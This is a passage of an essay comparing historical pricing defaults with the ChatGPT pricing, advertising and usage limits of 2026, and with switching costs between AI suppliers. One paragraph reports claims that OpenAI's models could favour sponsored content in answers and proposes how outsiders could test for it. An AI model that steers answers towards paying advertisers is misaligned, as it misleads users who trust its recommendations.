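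*AOL pricing draws fire* (CNNfn, 1996) describes how AOL moved existing members to its new plan unless they objected, which its chairman mentioned only partway through a letter to them. Members who used the service for five hours a month or less would have paid twice as much for no added benefit. Washington State's attorney general, Christine Gregoire, complained that AOL was treating silence as agreement. AOL settled with her office, which says the company gave members more notice and credited those who chose to return to the old plan. The states challenged how AOL had obtained consent but did not challenge the price.

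After AOL replaced hourly charges with a flat fee for unlimited access, demand overwhelmed its telephone lines. Members got busy signals, and some could not get through to cancel. Following thousands of complaints, AOL agreed with the Washington State Attorney General's Office and 35 other states to refund customers who had been unable to connect. AOL kept the flat fee and added capacity, although charging by the hour again could have ended the overload. In 1998 it raised the price to $21.95.

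Any provider could legally have gone back to hourly charges, but it would have lost its heaviest users to AT&T and others. Over time, people also formed habits, and companies built products, that assumed extra time online was free. For example, playing music from a web page all afternoon makes little sense at $2.95 an hour. Flat fees for home internet outlived dial-up, although some American cable companies later added monthly data limits.

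Flat fees for internet access may have lasted because they were popular rather than because they were locked in. Once the lines exist, another hour online costs a provider little, and a flat fee is easy to understand and to bill. Flat fees would probably have spread even if AOL had kept charging by the hour for another year, but AOL's history alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Mobile phones provide a partial test, because carriers that offered flat fees faced a real shortage of capacity.

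### Unlimited mobile data

AT&T stopped selling unlimited data to new mobile customers in 2010, and Verizon followed in 2011, according to Android Authority (2017). Smartphones and tablets were using up network capacity. *Verizon Ends Unlimited Data Plans, Introduces Tiered Pricing* (Eddy, 2011) gives Verizon's new monthly prices as $30 for 2 gigabytes, $50 for 5 and $80 for 10. Customers who already had unlimited plans could keep them, but Verizon later raised the price of those plans to push people off them.

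The limits lasted about six years. T-Mobile and Sprint, the two smaller national carriers, had both talked of ending their own unlimited plans, but from the summer of 2016 they heavily marketed new, cheaper ones. Their advertising targeted monthly data limits, which *Why Verizon Finally Caved on the Unlimited Data Plan* (Pressman, 2017) describes as one of the most hated features of wireless plans. In January 2017 Verizon's finance chief said that unlimited plans were "not something we feel the need to do" (CBS News, *Unlimited Data Plan Returns For Verizon Customers*), but Verizon launched one on 13 February. Within days, AT&T opened its own unlimited plan to all customers, at $100 for one line (Pressman, 2017, *AT&T Will Offer Unlimited Data Plans Without TV Subscription Rule*).

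Verizon needed only to announce a new plan to restore unlimited data, but the change was expensive, and the company had more to lose than its rivals. Pressman (2017), in *Inside Verizon's Decision to Go Unlimited*, notes that it had larger profit margins to protect and apparently less spare capacity, and that the new plan undercut many of its own prices.

The unlimited plans that carriers brought back were also a different product. Verizon charged $80 for a line and slowed customers' data once they had used 22 gigabytes, according to *Verizon rolls back unlimited data plans* (2017). In 2011, $80 bought 10 gigabytes, and calls cost extra. Customers got a flat bill again, but the carriers kept a way to ration the network. A company under pressure to keep a familiar price can often change what customers get for it, as OpenAI first planned to do with its $200 plan.

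Rivals mattered a great deal here, and a government decision had protected one of them. AT&T, which had withdrawn unlimited data, tried to buy T-Mobile in 2011 and gave up after the Justice Department sued to stop it. If the purchase had gone through, AT&T would have owned one of the two companies that forced unlimited data back onto the market.

### Newspapers that charged, stopped and charged again

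Most newspapers put their articles online for free in the 1990s and hoped to make money from advertising. In September 2005 the New York Times tried to charge for part of its site. TimesSelect cost $7.95 a month or $49.95 a year and covered the columnists and the archive, while the news stayed free. Two years later it had 787,000 users, of whom 227,000 paid, according to MediaPost's *NYT Discontinues TimesSelect; Declares Itself A Free Site* (2007). Another 471,200 were print subscribers who received it free, Fox News (2007) reported, and most of the rest were presumably students and teachers, who also had free access.

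TimesSelect brought in about $10 million a year, or roughly $44 for each paying user, and the company said the service had met expectations. The Times ended it in September 2007 because, according to Vivian Schiller, who ran the website, the company expected paying subscribers to grow slowly compared with online advertising. Mail & Guardian's *New York Times to end paid internet service* (2007) attributes the decision to the company's reasoning that a free site would earn more than a paid one.

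The forecast soon looked bad. The recession of 2008 cut advertising, and Google and later Facebook took much of the online advertising that newspapers had been counting on. In March 2011 the Times started charging again. Anyone could read 20 articles a month for free, and after that a subscription cost at least $15 for four weeks, or $195 a year, about four times the price of TimesSelect. By the end of 2011 about 390,000 people were paying for digital access. In November 2023 the company reported that it had passed 10 million subscribers, although some of them pay only for its games, recipes or sports coverage.

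The Times's meter overcame much of readers' resistance to paying for online news by charging only those who came often. In 2007 it had been reasonable to think that readers would never pay, because they had been reading news free for a decade and could easily switch to free rivals. The Times also succeeded partly because it published journalism people could not easily get elsewhere. A local paper that mostly reprinted agency reports would have found it much harder to charge, so the Times's success does not show that every publisher could have left the free model whenever it liked.

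Nobody had organised to defend free news, and each reader gained only a little from it. No law required newspapers to be free. A publisher could decide on its own to charge again, and needed only some software to do it.

### Free Basics in India

Facebook's Free Basics let customers of a partner mobile network open a selection of websites, including Facebook, without paying for data. Facebook brought the service to India in February 2015 and presented it as a way to get poor people online. Critics objected that it gave Facebook power over which parts of the internet poor people would see, and that websites outside the selection would lose out to those in it. The Indian carrier Airtel had proposed a similar scheme called Airtel Zero.

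In December 2015, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) opened a consultation on whether carriers could charge different prices for different websites. Facebook urged its Indian users to write in support of Free Basics, its service offering free access to selected websites, and campaigners for equal treatment of internet traffic organised against it. On 8 February 2016, the regulator banned carriers from charging different prices for different content (TRAI, 2016). TRAI's *Prohibition of Discriminatory Tariffs for Data Services Regulations, 2016* (2016) includes free data in its definition of "tariff", so offering some websites free while charging the normal price for the rest was discrimination.

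The rule also covered agreements that would evade the ban, and allowed cheaper access for emergency services and in public emergencies, according to The Hindu. Carriers that broke it faced a fine of 50,000 rupees a day, up to a maximum of 5 million, Business Standard (2016) reported. Even the maximum is small for a national telephone company, so the fine can hardly explain why companies complied. They also depended on the government for their licences. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days but kept offering it in other countries.

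The regulator acted when the service was a year old. Few Indian businesses depended on it, and its users had not had time to become a political constituency. A ban after ten years, with tens of millions of users, would have taken away something they relied on, and they would have complained to politicians. The early ban also had a drawback, because it removed one kind of free access before anyone had agreed on a replacement. TRAI conceded in a later consultation paper that it had not yet addressed how else to provide free data.

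### What separates the cases

The table sets each default against four conditions that might explain its fate.

| Default | Support from law or tax | Organised beneficiaries | Investment that depends on it | Could one company end it alone? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising on US radio | Yes, through licensing | Networks and stations | Large | No | Lasted |
| British licence fee | Yes | The BBC | Large | No | Lasted, under review |
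| US employer health insurance | Yes, through tax | Employers, unions | Large | Only for its own staff | Lasted |
| Flat-rate home internet | No | None | Large, but spread widely | Only for its own customers | Lasted |
| Unlimited mobile data | No | None | Small | Only for its own customers | Withdrawn in 2010–11, restored in 2017 |
| Free newspaper websites | No | None | Small | Only for its own site | Partly replaced by subscriptions |
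| Free Basics in India | No | Facebook and its partner | Small | Yes | Ended by regulation |

Legal support is the clearest difference between the defaults that lasted and the others. Three cases had it, and in each a serious attempt at change failed: the senators' in 1934, the Peacock inquiry's in 1986, and Congress's, through a tax that it repealed in 2019. A law can also end a default, as Free Basics shows, but legal protection raises the number of people who must agree to a change, because a legislature has to act. A group that would lose a great deal can usually lobby harder than a public whose members would each gain a little.

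Flat-rate internet access is the exception, since it lasted without any legal support. People had made investments that depended on it, but they were scattered and never had to lobby. Competition protected flat fees instead, because any provider could end them for its own customers but none wanted to go first. The case leaves open whether dependent investment keeps a default in place or merely results from its popularity.

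A company that can change a default on its own can also change it back. Verizon withdrew unlimited data by announcement and restored it when rivals took its customers. The New York Times stopped charging readers in 2007 and began again in 2011. Defaults that one company can change tend to follow market conditions, which may shift within a few years. The licence fee and the tax exclusion could not follow market conditions in this way, which protected them from hasty reversal but also kept them in place after their original reasons had gone.

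In every case that lasted, the price changed but the way of charging stayed the same. The British broadcasting licence fee rose from 10 shillings (£0.50) to £180. AOL raised its flat fee within two years but kept it flat. Monthly payment for AI subscriptions is therefore more likely to last than the price of about $20.

By these tests, the AI subscription looks more like a mobile data plan than the licence fee, because no law supports it and any supplier can change its own terms. Advertising in ChatGPT resembles early American radio advertising in that the income pays for a service people come to expect, but no licensing system supports it. Payments can partly take the place of law, as when Google pays phone makers to keep its search engine as the default. A law that let only approved users have the strongest AI models would be more like the tax exclusion.

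### The defaults that nobody remembers

These cases are a poor sample because historians write about the ones where something interesting happened. Early arrangements often disappear and leave little trace. Several disappeared in the histories above. Manufacturers at first planned to sell British listeners specially marked radio sets to help pay for the BBC, but that scheme soon broke down. AT&T's claimed monopoly of radio advertising was gone within about a year. AOL's hourly charges, once normal for online services, are now remembered mainly because a flat fee replaced them.

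A default that lasts also starts to look inevitable. Smulyan writes that most Americans accept commercial broadcasting as inevitable and have forgotten the struggle over it. When people forget such struggles, it becomes hard to identify the alternatives that lost, and without knowing those alternatives, nobody can say how often early choices last.

Studying only the defaults that lasted can greatly distort the evidence. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 early defaults have support from law or tax, and that 20 of those 200 last for fifty years, along with 5 of the other 800. A historian who studied only the survivors would find that 20 out of 25, or 80 percent, had legal support, and might conclude that legal support makes a default permanent. Yet 90 percent of the legally supported defaults would have disappeared. Legal support would still matter, since it would raise the chance of lasting from less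 than 1 percent to 10 percent, but the historian could not calculate either rate from the survivors alone.

The six cases include reversals as well as prices and rules that lasted, which gives some indication of what the lasting ones had that the others lacked. The cases can't show how often prices and access rules last, because even the reversals are famous, and an obscure failure, such as an unsuccessful pricing plan at a small internet provider in 1996, would have been missed. With four conditions and only six cases, an explanation could also easily fit by chance, particularly since legal support, organised beneficiaries and dependent investment tend to occur together.

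Whether a default seems to have lasted also depends on when we judge it. Free news seemed settled in 2008, as did the end of unlimited mobile data in 2012. The licence fee looked far more secure in 1990 than it does now.

A proper estimate of how often early pricing plans and access rules last would require a list of all of them in one market, from a year when no one yet knew which would matter. Someone would then check which were still in force ten and twenty years later. Old trade magazines and price lists would make this possible for internet access or mobile phones. For AI, the list would have to include the plans of companies that later fail, and it would be easiest to compile while those companies are still publishing their prices.

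## Free tiers, subscriptions and advertising

ChatGPT accounts for a good part of any list of early AI prices. In 2026 alone, OpenAI added plans at $100 and $500, brought its $8 plan to the United States, put advertising on its two cheapest tiers, and changed the usage limits on its paid plans several times. It kept the $20 price, and research on how people judge prices suggests why.

### How a price becomes a norm

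Few customers know what a service costs to run, so they judge its price against a reference price, the one they regard as normal. That may be what they paid last month or what a rival charges. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler studied how reference prices affect judgments of fairness in *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986). In their telephone surveys in Canada, 82 percent of respondents said it was unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a snowstorm. But 79 percent accepted a grocer charging 30 cents more for lettuce because the wholesale price had risen by 30 cents. People also objected less when a seller ended a discount than when it raised the usual price by the same amount.

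An AI company that wants more money from its subscribers can hardly blame rising costs while the price of running a given model keeps falling. It will usually find it easier to keep the monthly price the same and include less. It can also give away extra usage without changing what people regard as normal, as long as it labels the extra as temporary. In spring 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* page offered double the usual allowance for Codex, its coding assistant, on the $100 plan until 31 May, and showed the normal figure crossed out beside the doubled one.

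Making a product free increases demand by more than the price cut alone would explain. Kristina Shampanier, Nina Mazar and Dan Ariely demonstrated this in *Zero as a Special Price* (2007) by selling customers one chocolate each, either a Lindt truffle or a Hershey's Kiss, a much more ordinary chocolate. With the truffle at 15 cents and the Kiss at 1 cent, 73 percent of customers chose the truffle. When the researchers cut both prices by one cent, 69 percent chose the Kiss, which was now free.

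Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning cannot explain the switch. People who first bought the truffle valued it at least 14 cents more than the Kiss, and the price gap was still 14 cents afterwards, so they should still have preferred it. Newcomers who would otherwise have bought nothing could raise the free Kiss's share, but they can't explain why fewer people bought truffles than before. The trouble of finding a coin can't fully explain the drop either, because the effect also appeared in a cafeteria where customers were already paying for a meal. Most people also preferred a free $10 Amazon gift certificate to a $20 one for $7, which would have left them $3 better off.

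The researchers suspected that people like free things because there is no downside to weigh. They asked participants to rate offers by picking one of five faces, from very unhappy to very happy, and the free Kiss scored highest by far, according to The Decision Lab's *The Impact Of FREE On Consumer Decision-Making*. The effect disappeared when they made participants analyse the options carefully. The encyclopedia entry *Zero price effect* cites later research that found the effect is stronger for things people buy for pleasure.

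This suggests that charging $1 a month for a free AI system would drive away far more people than raising a fee from $8 to $9. People would also have to enter a card number, a nuisance that the cafeteria experiment was designed to avoid. But the effect may be weaker for AI than for chocolate, since people usually think longer about a subscription and many use chatbots for work.

### From last resort to business model

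In May 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called combining ads with AI "uniquely unsettling" and described advertising as "a last resort". PC Gamer's *Here we go* quotes these remarks alongside a January 2026 post in which Altman wrote that many people want to use a lot of AI without paying for it. According to the magazine, ChatGPT had about 800 million users, 5 percent of whom were paying.

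OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, or less than $5 (Willison, 2026). The American price was $8. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced the American launch on 16 January, along with a coming test of ads on the Free and Go plans. OpenAI promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers, that it would not sell users' data to advertisers or optimise for time spent in the app, and that it would always offer a way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan.

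OpenAI could keep that last promise and still put ads on the $20 plan, as long as a more expensive plan stayed ad-free. *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that OpenAI left open the possibility of extending ads to other paid tiers.

The test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults. OpenAI placed ads below the answers, excluded users it believed to be under 18, and kept ads away from conversations about health and politics. Free users could opt out of ads in exchange for fewer messages a day.

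In late July, OpenAI cut the API price of Luna, the smallest model in its GPT-5.6 family, by 80 percent, three weeks after releasing it, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布：开放免费用户与ChatGPT文字畅聊* (2026). On 6 August, OpenAI announced in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) that Luna would become the default model on the Free and Go plans, and that both would get unlimited text chats. It did not explain whether people who refuse ads would also get unlimited chats.

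Free users still could not use the strongest models. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT and restricts free users* notes that the free plan once included some access to OpenAI's frontier reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new "Think" button gives Luna, the free model, more time but does not switch to a stronger model. OpenAI objected that free users were better off than before, which The Decoder accepted. In OpenAI's internal test on financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were 62 percent less common with Luna than with the previous free model, and 68 percent less common with Sol, the larger paid model. The two were therefore close on factual accuracy, but the test did not measure how well they handle long, difficult tasks.

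On 31 August, less than 200 days after the first ads, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported an annualised advertising run rate of $1 billion and more than a billion weekly users. An annualised run rate scales a recent period's income up to twelve months, so an unusually good week can inflate it. Before the holiday season the figure was $2 billion. By early December it had reached $3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), but Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave that figure just after the Cyber Monday sales.

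### Three parts of the default, tested separately

OpenAI's $20 and $200 plans cost the same in the autumn of 2026 as they did in January, but the company changed the number of plans and how much use each includes. In April it added a plan between the two, with five times the Codex allowance of the $20 plan, according to Business Today's *OpenAI introduces new ChatGPT Pro Plan* (2026). On 13 July it lifted a limit on how much $20 subscribers could use Codex and Work, its tool for longer office tasks, in any five hours. It restored the limit on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) called the limits annoying, although they had applied until July.

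The planned cut to the $200 plan in September went further. OpenAI tried to soften it by promising not to bring back the five-hour limit on that plan, as Constantin reported, but subscribers still complained, and the company backed down a month later.

In November OpenAI announced a more basic change. According to its *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, the $20, Pro and Business plans would have a single allowance for ChatGPT and Codex from December, measured in tokens. Quick everyday chats would not count toward it. Stronger models and harder tasks would use more of it, and subscribers who ran out could wait, upgrade or buy credits. OpenAI expected most users to wait no more often than before, but Keverenge (2026) pointed out in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* that it did not disclose the size of the new allowance.

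Subscribers disliked the change. TechRadar's *'Worst decision ever by OpenAI'* predicted on 3 November that many paying customers would be unhappy, and its December headline *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* quotes an unhappy customer. But complaining takes little effort, and the number of subscribers who cancelled, which OpenAI knows, would be better evidence of how firmly people hold to the old terms.

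The $20 subscription price has become a norm that OpenAI avoids changing, while the usage allowance it buys changes every few months. This follows the pattern of mobile data plans in 2017.

**The expectation of free access.** In 2026 OpenAI made free text chat more generous, and adding advertising seems to have been easier than charging users. There is no sign that the ads drove people away. Weekly users rose from about 800 million, by PC Gamer's estimate, to 1.2 billion in September, by OpenAI's count. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) judged growth in the first half of the year slower than expected, but there is no evidence that the ads caused this.

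Rivals would make it hard for OpenAI to withdraw free access on its own. Google and Meta have long earned much of their income from digital advertising (杨, 2026, *ChatGPT 广告年化收入运行率已达 10 亿美元*), so both can pay for free AI with ads they sell elsewhere. Google also earns money directly from AI products. By January, it and Microsoft were already making billions from AI-powered ad placements, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT opens ads to 700M users* (2026). Anthropic took the opposite position on advertising and mocked OpenAI's ads in its first Super Bowl campaign. Its income comes mainly from subscriptions and API customers, so they and its investors cover the cost of its free users. If Anthropic or OpenAI made its free users pay, Google and Meta would still have a free product to offer them.

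No one has tried a joint withdrawal of free access, so it is unknown whether users would still expect it afterward. Newspapers eventually got readers to pay by metering the most frequent ones, and OpenAI could in principle do the same. In August, however, it removed the limit on the number of free text chats, and it now charges for the better model instead. This restriction is probably easier to maintain, since many free users may not notice which model they are using.

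OpenAI lets free users refuse ads in exchange for fewer messages, and the number who do so would show what people want from free access. If most accept ads to keep their messages, they mainly expect not to pay, and advertising meets that expectation. If many give up messages to avoid ads, there is demand for an arrangement other than advertising or subscriptions. OpenAI has not said how many users have refused ads.

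OpenAI introduced ads 20 months after Altman called them a "last resort", so an executive's public dislike of advertising did not prevent it. Nobody has tried to remove the ads, so there is no direct evidence of how hard that would be. At $3 billion a year, they bring in about $2.50 for each of 1.2 billion weekly users. To replace that income, OpenAI would need 12.5 million more subscribers at $240 a year, or about 1 percent of its weekly users. It took in $20 billion in 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, so losing the ads would mean losing about 15 percent of that year's revenue, which would be painful but affordable.

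The number of people who would object to removing the ads is growing faster than the income alone suggests. By the end of August OpenAI had tens of thousands of advertisers, more than 50 technology and measurement partners, and a self-service system that had been open to small businesses since May. OpenAI is also preparing to sell shares to the public and has to justify a valuation of $852 billion, 杨 reports. Fast-growing advertising income helps justify that valuation. After a share sale, investors would have a forecast that includes advertising, and managers who removed the ads would have to explain the shortfall every quarter. No law protects the advertisers, though, so OpenAI could still remove the ads.

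### Token prices and the subsidy question

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compiles 62 price records from 2020 to 2026 and reports that token prices fell about 600-fold, from $60 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also far better than GPT-3. Token prices are the best public evidence on whether, as many people suspect, AI is cheap only because investors are paying for it and prices will rise once customers depend on it.

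Comparing only the two endpoints makes the price fall look faster than it usually was. A 600-fold fall in under five years means the price halved about every six months, but Du's fitted trends are slower and differ by tier.

| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Time for the price to halve | Share of price differences the trend explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 19% |
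| Mid | $0.50 to $5 | 1.55 years | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 3% |

Flagship prices show no clear decline, since the trend explains only 3 percent of the differences among them. But this is partly because Du defines the tiers by price. If a flagship model's successor sells for less than $5, it counts in the tier below, so its lower price is left out of the flagship trend. Du's example for the middle tier starts with GPT-4 at $30 in March 2023, when it was the best model anyone could buy, and ends with GPT-4.1 at $2 in April 2025. The sounder conclusion is that a given level of ability gets cheaper quickly, while companies keep charging a lot for their newest and best models.

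OpenAI's price cuts in July 2026 followed this pattern. Luna fell from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens and from $6 to $1.20 per million output tokens. Terra, the middle model, became 20 percent cheaper. Sol, the strongest, stayed at $5 and $30 until OpenAI released a cheaper Sol model in September.

These prices make it possible to estimate what a free user costs. Suppose someone sends five messages a day, and for each one the model reads 2,000 tokens (including the earlier conversation) and writes 400. In a year it reads 3.65 million tokens and writes 0.73 million, which would cost about $8 at Luna's July price and about $1.60 at the new price. Ad revenue of about $2.50 per weekly user would cover the second amount but not the first. List prices may be above or below OpenAI's real costs, and images, files and voice cost more, but everyday free text chat no longer seems to need much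 subsidy. Any subsidy it does need shrinks each time the price of a given ability falls.

OpenAI as a whole spends more than it earns. The Financial Times estimated its 2025 loss at just under $8 billion, according to PC Gamer. Its computing power that year cost an estimated $9 billion or more, less than half its revenue. If those figures are roughly right, customers together paid more than the computing cost, and the loss came from OpenAI's other spending. These company-wide figures do not show whether any particular plan makes money.

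Flat-fee plans that include agents seem the most likely to be subsidized. At Sol's July price, $20 would buy about 670,000 output tokens if none of it went on input. A person chatting might take months to use that many, while a coding agent working on a large program could use them in a day. Light users' fees can cover heavy users up to a point, but there will be fewer light users if agents become common. The five-hour limits, the attempted cut to the $200 plan and the move to counting tokens are what one would expect from a company that found this arrangement too expensive.

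Du gives a reason to doubt that flagship prices are low, let alone subsidised. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its reasoning model R1 at $0.55 per million input tokens, when OpenAI's comparable o1 cost $15. Du concludes that the high price of reasoning models reflected market power rather than cost. The gap shows that OpenAI could be undercut by a wide margin, but nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it made money at $0.55. Du also estimates that OpenAI's market share fell from 65 percent to 34 percent between 2023 and early 2026. If that is right, OpenAI has been losing the share it would need for any plan to capture the market and then raise prices.

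Low prices for ordinary chat are therefore probably not a temporary subsidy, but flat fees for unlimited use of the best models may well be. People who build their work around those flat-fee plans should expect the terms to change.

### What advertising pays for and what it rewards

The argument for ads is that they fund access for people who can't or won't pay. OpenAI's CFO, Sarah Friar, told a panel at Davos in January that the company's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as 'Strong Business Model'*, 2026). An $8 monthly subscription costs $96 a year, which is a lot of money in much of the world, and free access attracts people who wouldn't pay even a small fee. OpenAI also has a commercial motive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) links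 the decision to a possible share listing and the need for more kinds of revenue.

It is less clear how much access the ads have paid for so far. The free plan existed for three years without them. When unlimited text chats arrived, ads were bringing in at most about $1 a year per weekly user, while the cut in Luna's price lowered the yearly cost of serving the user in the example above by more than $6. Cheaper models seem to have contributed more to free access in 2026 than advertising did.

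Social media companies earn more when people stay longer, and critics fear that a chatbot with ads would learn to keep people talking. OpenAI has addressed this directly by promising not to optimise for time spent. But it reports that most of its ad campaigns are now billed per click or aim at a result such as a sale. Its income therefore rises when people act on an ad, which gives it a reason to make ads persuasive. OpenAI matches ads to the current conversation and, where settings allow, to a person's wider use of ChatGPT, and people tell a chatbot much more about what they want than they type into a search box.

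Subscriptions also create an awkward incentive, because a company earns most from subscribers who pay every month but hardly use the service. People can end up paying for little, but this incentive gives the company no reason to influence what they buy.

The worst outcome would be a chatbot that recommends products because their makers paid. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* describes reports from December 2025 that OpenAI's models could favour sponsored content in their answers. When OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT the following month, Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, wrote that they would not influence answers.

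The public evidence for that promise is thin and comes mostly from OpenAI. In March OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. But users who could not tell that an answer had changed would go on trusting it. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reported that some advertising agencies complained in August that they saw no results from ChatGPT ads. These complaints are weak evidence that the answers were not steering people towards the agencies' clients, because poor targeting would explain them just as well, and OpenAI cites a retailer that earned back three times what it spent.

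The separation between ads and answers could also weaken without anyone breaking the promise. OpenAI plans to let people ask an ad questions and talks of more "native" ways for businesses to deal with customers inside ChatGPT. Someone who has just talked with an advertiser in the same window may not remember which part was ChatGPT's answer.

Outsiders could test the promise fairly cheaply. Because free users can refuse ads, researchers could put the same shopping questions to two free accounts using the same model, one with ads and one without, and count how often each account's answers name an advertiser. This comparison would miss a change that affected every account, such as training the model to prefer certain brands. To catch such a change, they could ask the same questions for a month, buy ads for one of the products through the self-service system, and keep asking for several more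 months to see whether ChatGPT started to recommend that product more often.

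## Switching costs for people, companies and governments

A ChatGPT user who dislikes the ads can open a rival's app within a minute, but that app will have no information about the user. A company that changes model supplier has to retest its software, and a government may have to retrain thousands of staff. The higher these switching costs are, the further a supplier can raise its price or worsen its terms before customers leave.

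### A low price first and a high one later

The economists Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer set out the standard reasoning in a 2007 survey, *Coordination and Lock-In*. Suppose that serving a customer costs any supplier 10 a year, that the customer needs the service for two years, and that changing supplier costs the customer 6. In the second year, a rival offers the service at cost, but switching to it would cost the customer 16 in total. The existing supplier can therefore charge up to 16 and make a profit of 6. Suppliers foresee that profit and compete for it in the first year, which pushes the opening price down to 4. Over the two years the customer pays 20, which is what the service costs to supply.

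The early discount fully offsets the higher later price only if suppliers compete for new customers. If there is only one supplier in the first year, the customer may pay 10 then and 16 later. The discount also helps little when one person benefits from it and another pays the later price, as when an official accepts nearly free software and a successor has to pay for it. A start-up that cannot afford to lose 6 on every customer for a year may never get to compete.

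If there is a third year, rivals have a reason to offer an opening price of 4 again in the second, because they can charge 16 in the third. Moving in the second year then costs the customer 4 + 6 = 10, so the existing supplier can charge only 10 that year and has to wait until the third for its profit. As long as rivals keep making generous offers to new customers, existing customers are fairly safe. AI suppliers still make such offers, but existing customers will be at risk when they stop.

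### What a customer leaves behind

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) lists what ties users to the large American AI companies. Individuals are tied mostly by their chat history and the personalisation built on it. Someone who has spent a year discussing an illness or a novel with a chatbot loses a good deal by leaving, while someone who uses it for recipes loses almost nothing.

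For a company that builds software on a model, prompts and tests are probably the larger switching cost. Developers write prompts to suit one model's behavior, and a prompt that gets a clean table from one model may get a table and three paragraphs of commentary from another. If a company has 200 prompts, and adjusting and retesting each one takes two hours at $100 an hour, switching costs $40,000. A saving of $5,000 a month would cover that in eight months.

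But staying with a supplier doesn't avoid this work, because its new versions also behave differently. In a survey by the venture firm Menlo Ventures, 66 percent of companies had upgraded to a newer model from an existing supplier within a year, while only 11 percent had changed supplier (Costa, 2026, *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*). A company that has to retest everything for an upgrade can test a rival's model at the same time with little extra work.

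Connections to other tools also take work to rebuild. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex hold permissions and passwords, and companies build these agents into the systems that test and release their software. Contracts matter most to banks, hospitals and public bodies, which need a supplier they can hold liable and proof of how it handles data. These organizations have to repeat the security review and negotiation for each supplier.

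Staff also learn how a particular AI model fails and how to work around it. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-period economic model in which switching costs grow as the customer uses the product. If this learning effect is strong, the supplier charges a low fee at first, because early use builds the experience that later keeps the customer. If it is weak, the supplier charges a high fee from the start and lets the customer leave when a rival arrives. The economic model is not based on data, but it gives a reason to look closely at a cheap opening offer that comes with a lot of training.

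Switching suppliers during a long conversation adds a cost that is easier to measure. Each time a user writes something, the software sends the whole conversation to the model again. The supplier keeps a processed copy of what it has already read, called a cache, and charges much less for reading it again. A new supplier has no such copy. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, sent identical histories to a DeepSeek model that had them in its cache and to a model from Alibaba's Qwen family that did not. The charge for the Qwen model was 13 times as high for a history of 10,000 tokens and 26 times as high for one of 200,000.

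Those multiples mostly measure the caching discount that the customer gives up by switching. When DeepSeek also had to read the history from scratch, Qwen was 44 to 47 percent cheaper. The customer pays the extra charge only once per conversation, because the new supplier then has its own cache. At the list prices the researchers give, reading the 200,000 tokens on Qwen cost about 3 US cents. On a model that charges $5 per million input tokens, it would cost about a dollar. That would add up for a company with a million open conversations, but it could finish those with the old supplier and start new ones with the new supplier. The experiment covered only two cheap models, so the multiples could differ a lot for other pairs.

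### Whether customers stayed because leaving was hard

Some evidence of AI lock-in comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through one API. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, handled on average 80 percent of the tokens there. Closed models cost about six times as much as open models, although open models usually matched them on benchmarks within three to six months. Nagle and Yue estimated that moving customers to open models that were cheaper and better would have saved $24.8 billion across the whole market in 2025. Nagle told MIT Sloan that most organisations don't need to pay six times as much for such a small improvement.

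The study could not separate switching costs from brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models, or qualities that benchmarks miss. OpenRouter is also an odd place to look for switching costs, because developers there can change models without a new contract or connection. If customers still paid six times as much, the difficulty of connecting to a rival was probably not the reason. The marketplace handled just under 1 percent of the total market, so the $24.8 billion is a rough extrapolation.

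The pattern then reversed within a year. Open-weight models handled 31 percent of tokens on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the last full week of November 2026, according to the company's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Kitson (2026) reported in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that their share on a second platform, run by the software company Vercel, reached 56 percent in August. Closed models still took nearly three-quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter because they cost so much more.

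This reversal shows that the market was open, but it is weaker evidence that customers left. OpenRouter's weekly traffic grew from 5.4 trillion tokens to 250 trillion over the same period, and closed models' traffic grew from about 3.7 trillion to about 55 trillion, a fifteenfold increase. Every customer who used a closed model in December 2025 could have stayed with it while new customers and new uses went to open models. OpenRouter could find out by following the accounts that existed in December 2025 and seeing what they bought a year later.

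Some customers did leave. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Switching costs like those in the example above are trivial compared with a saving of that size.

### Several suppliers, but mostly one at a time

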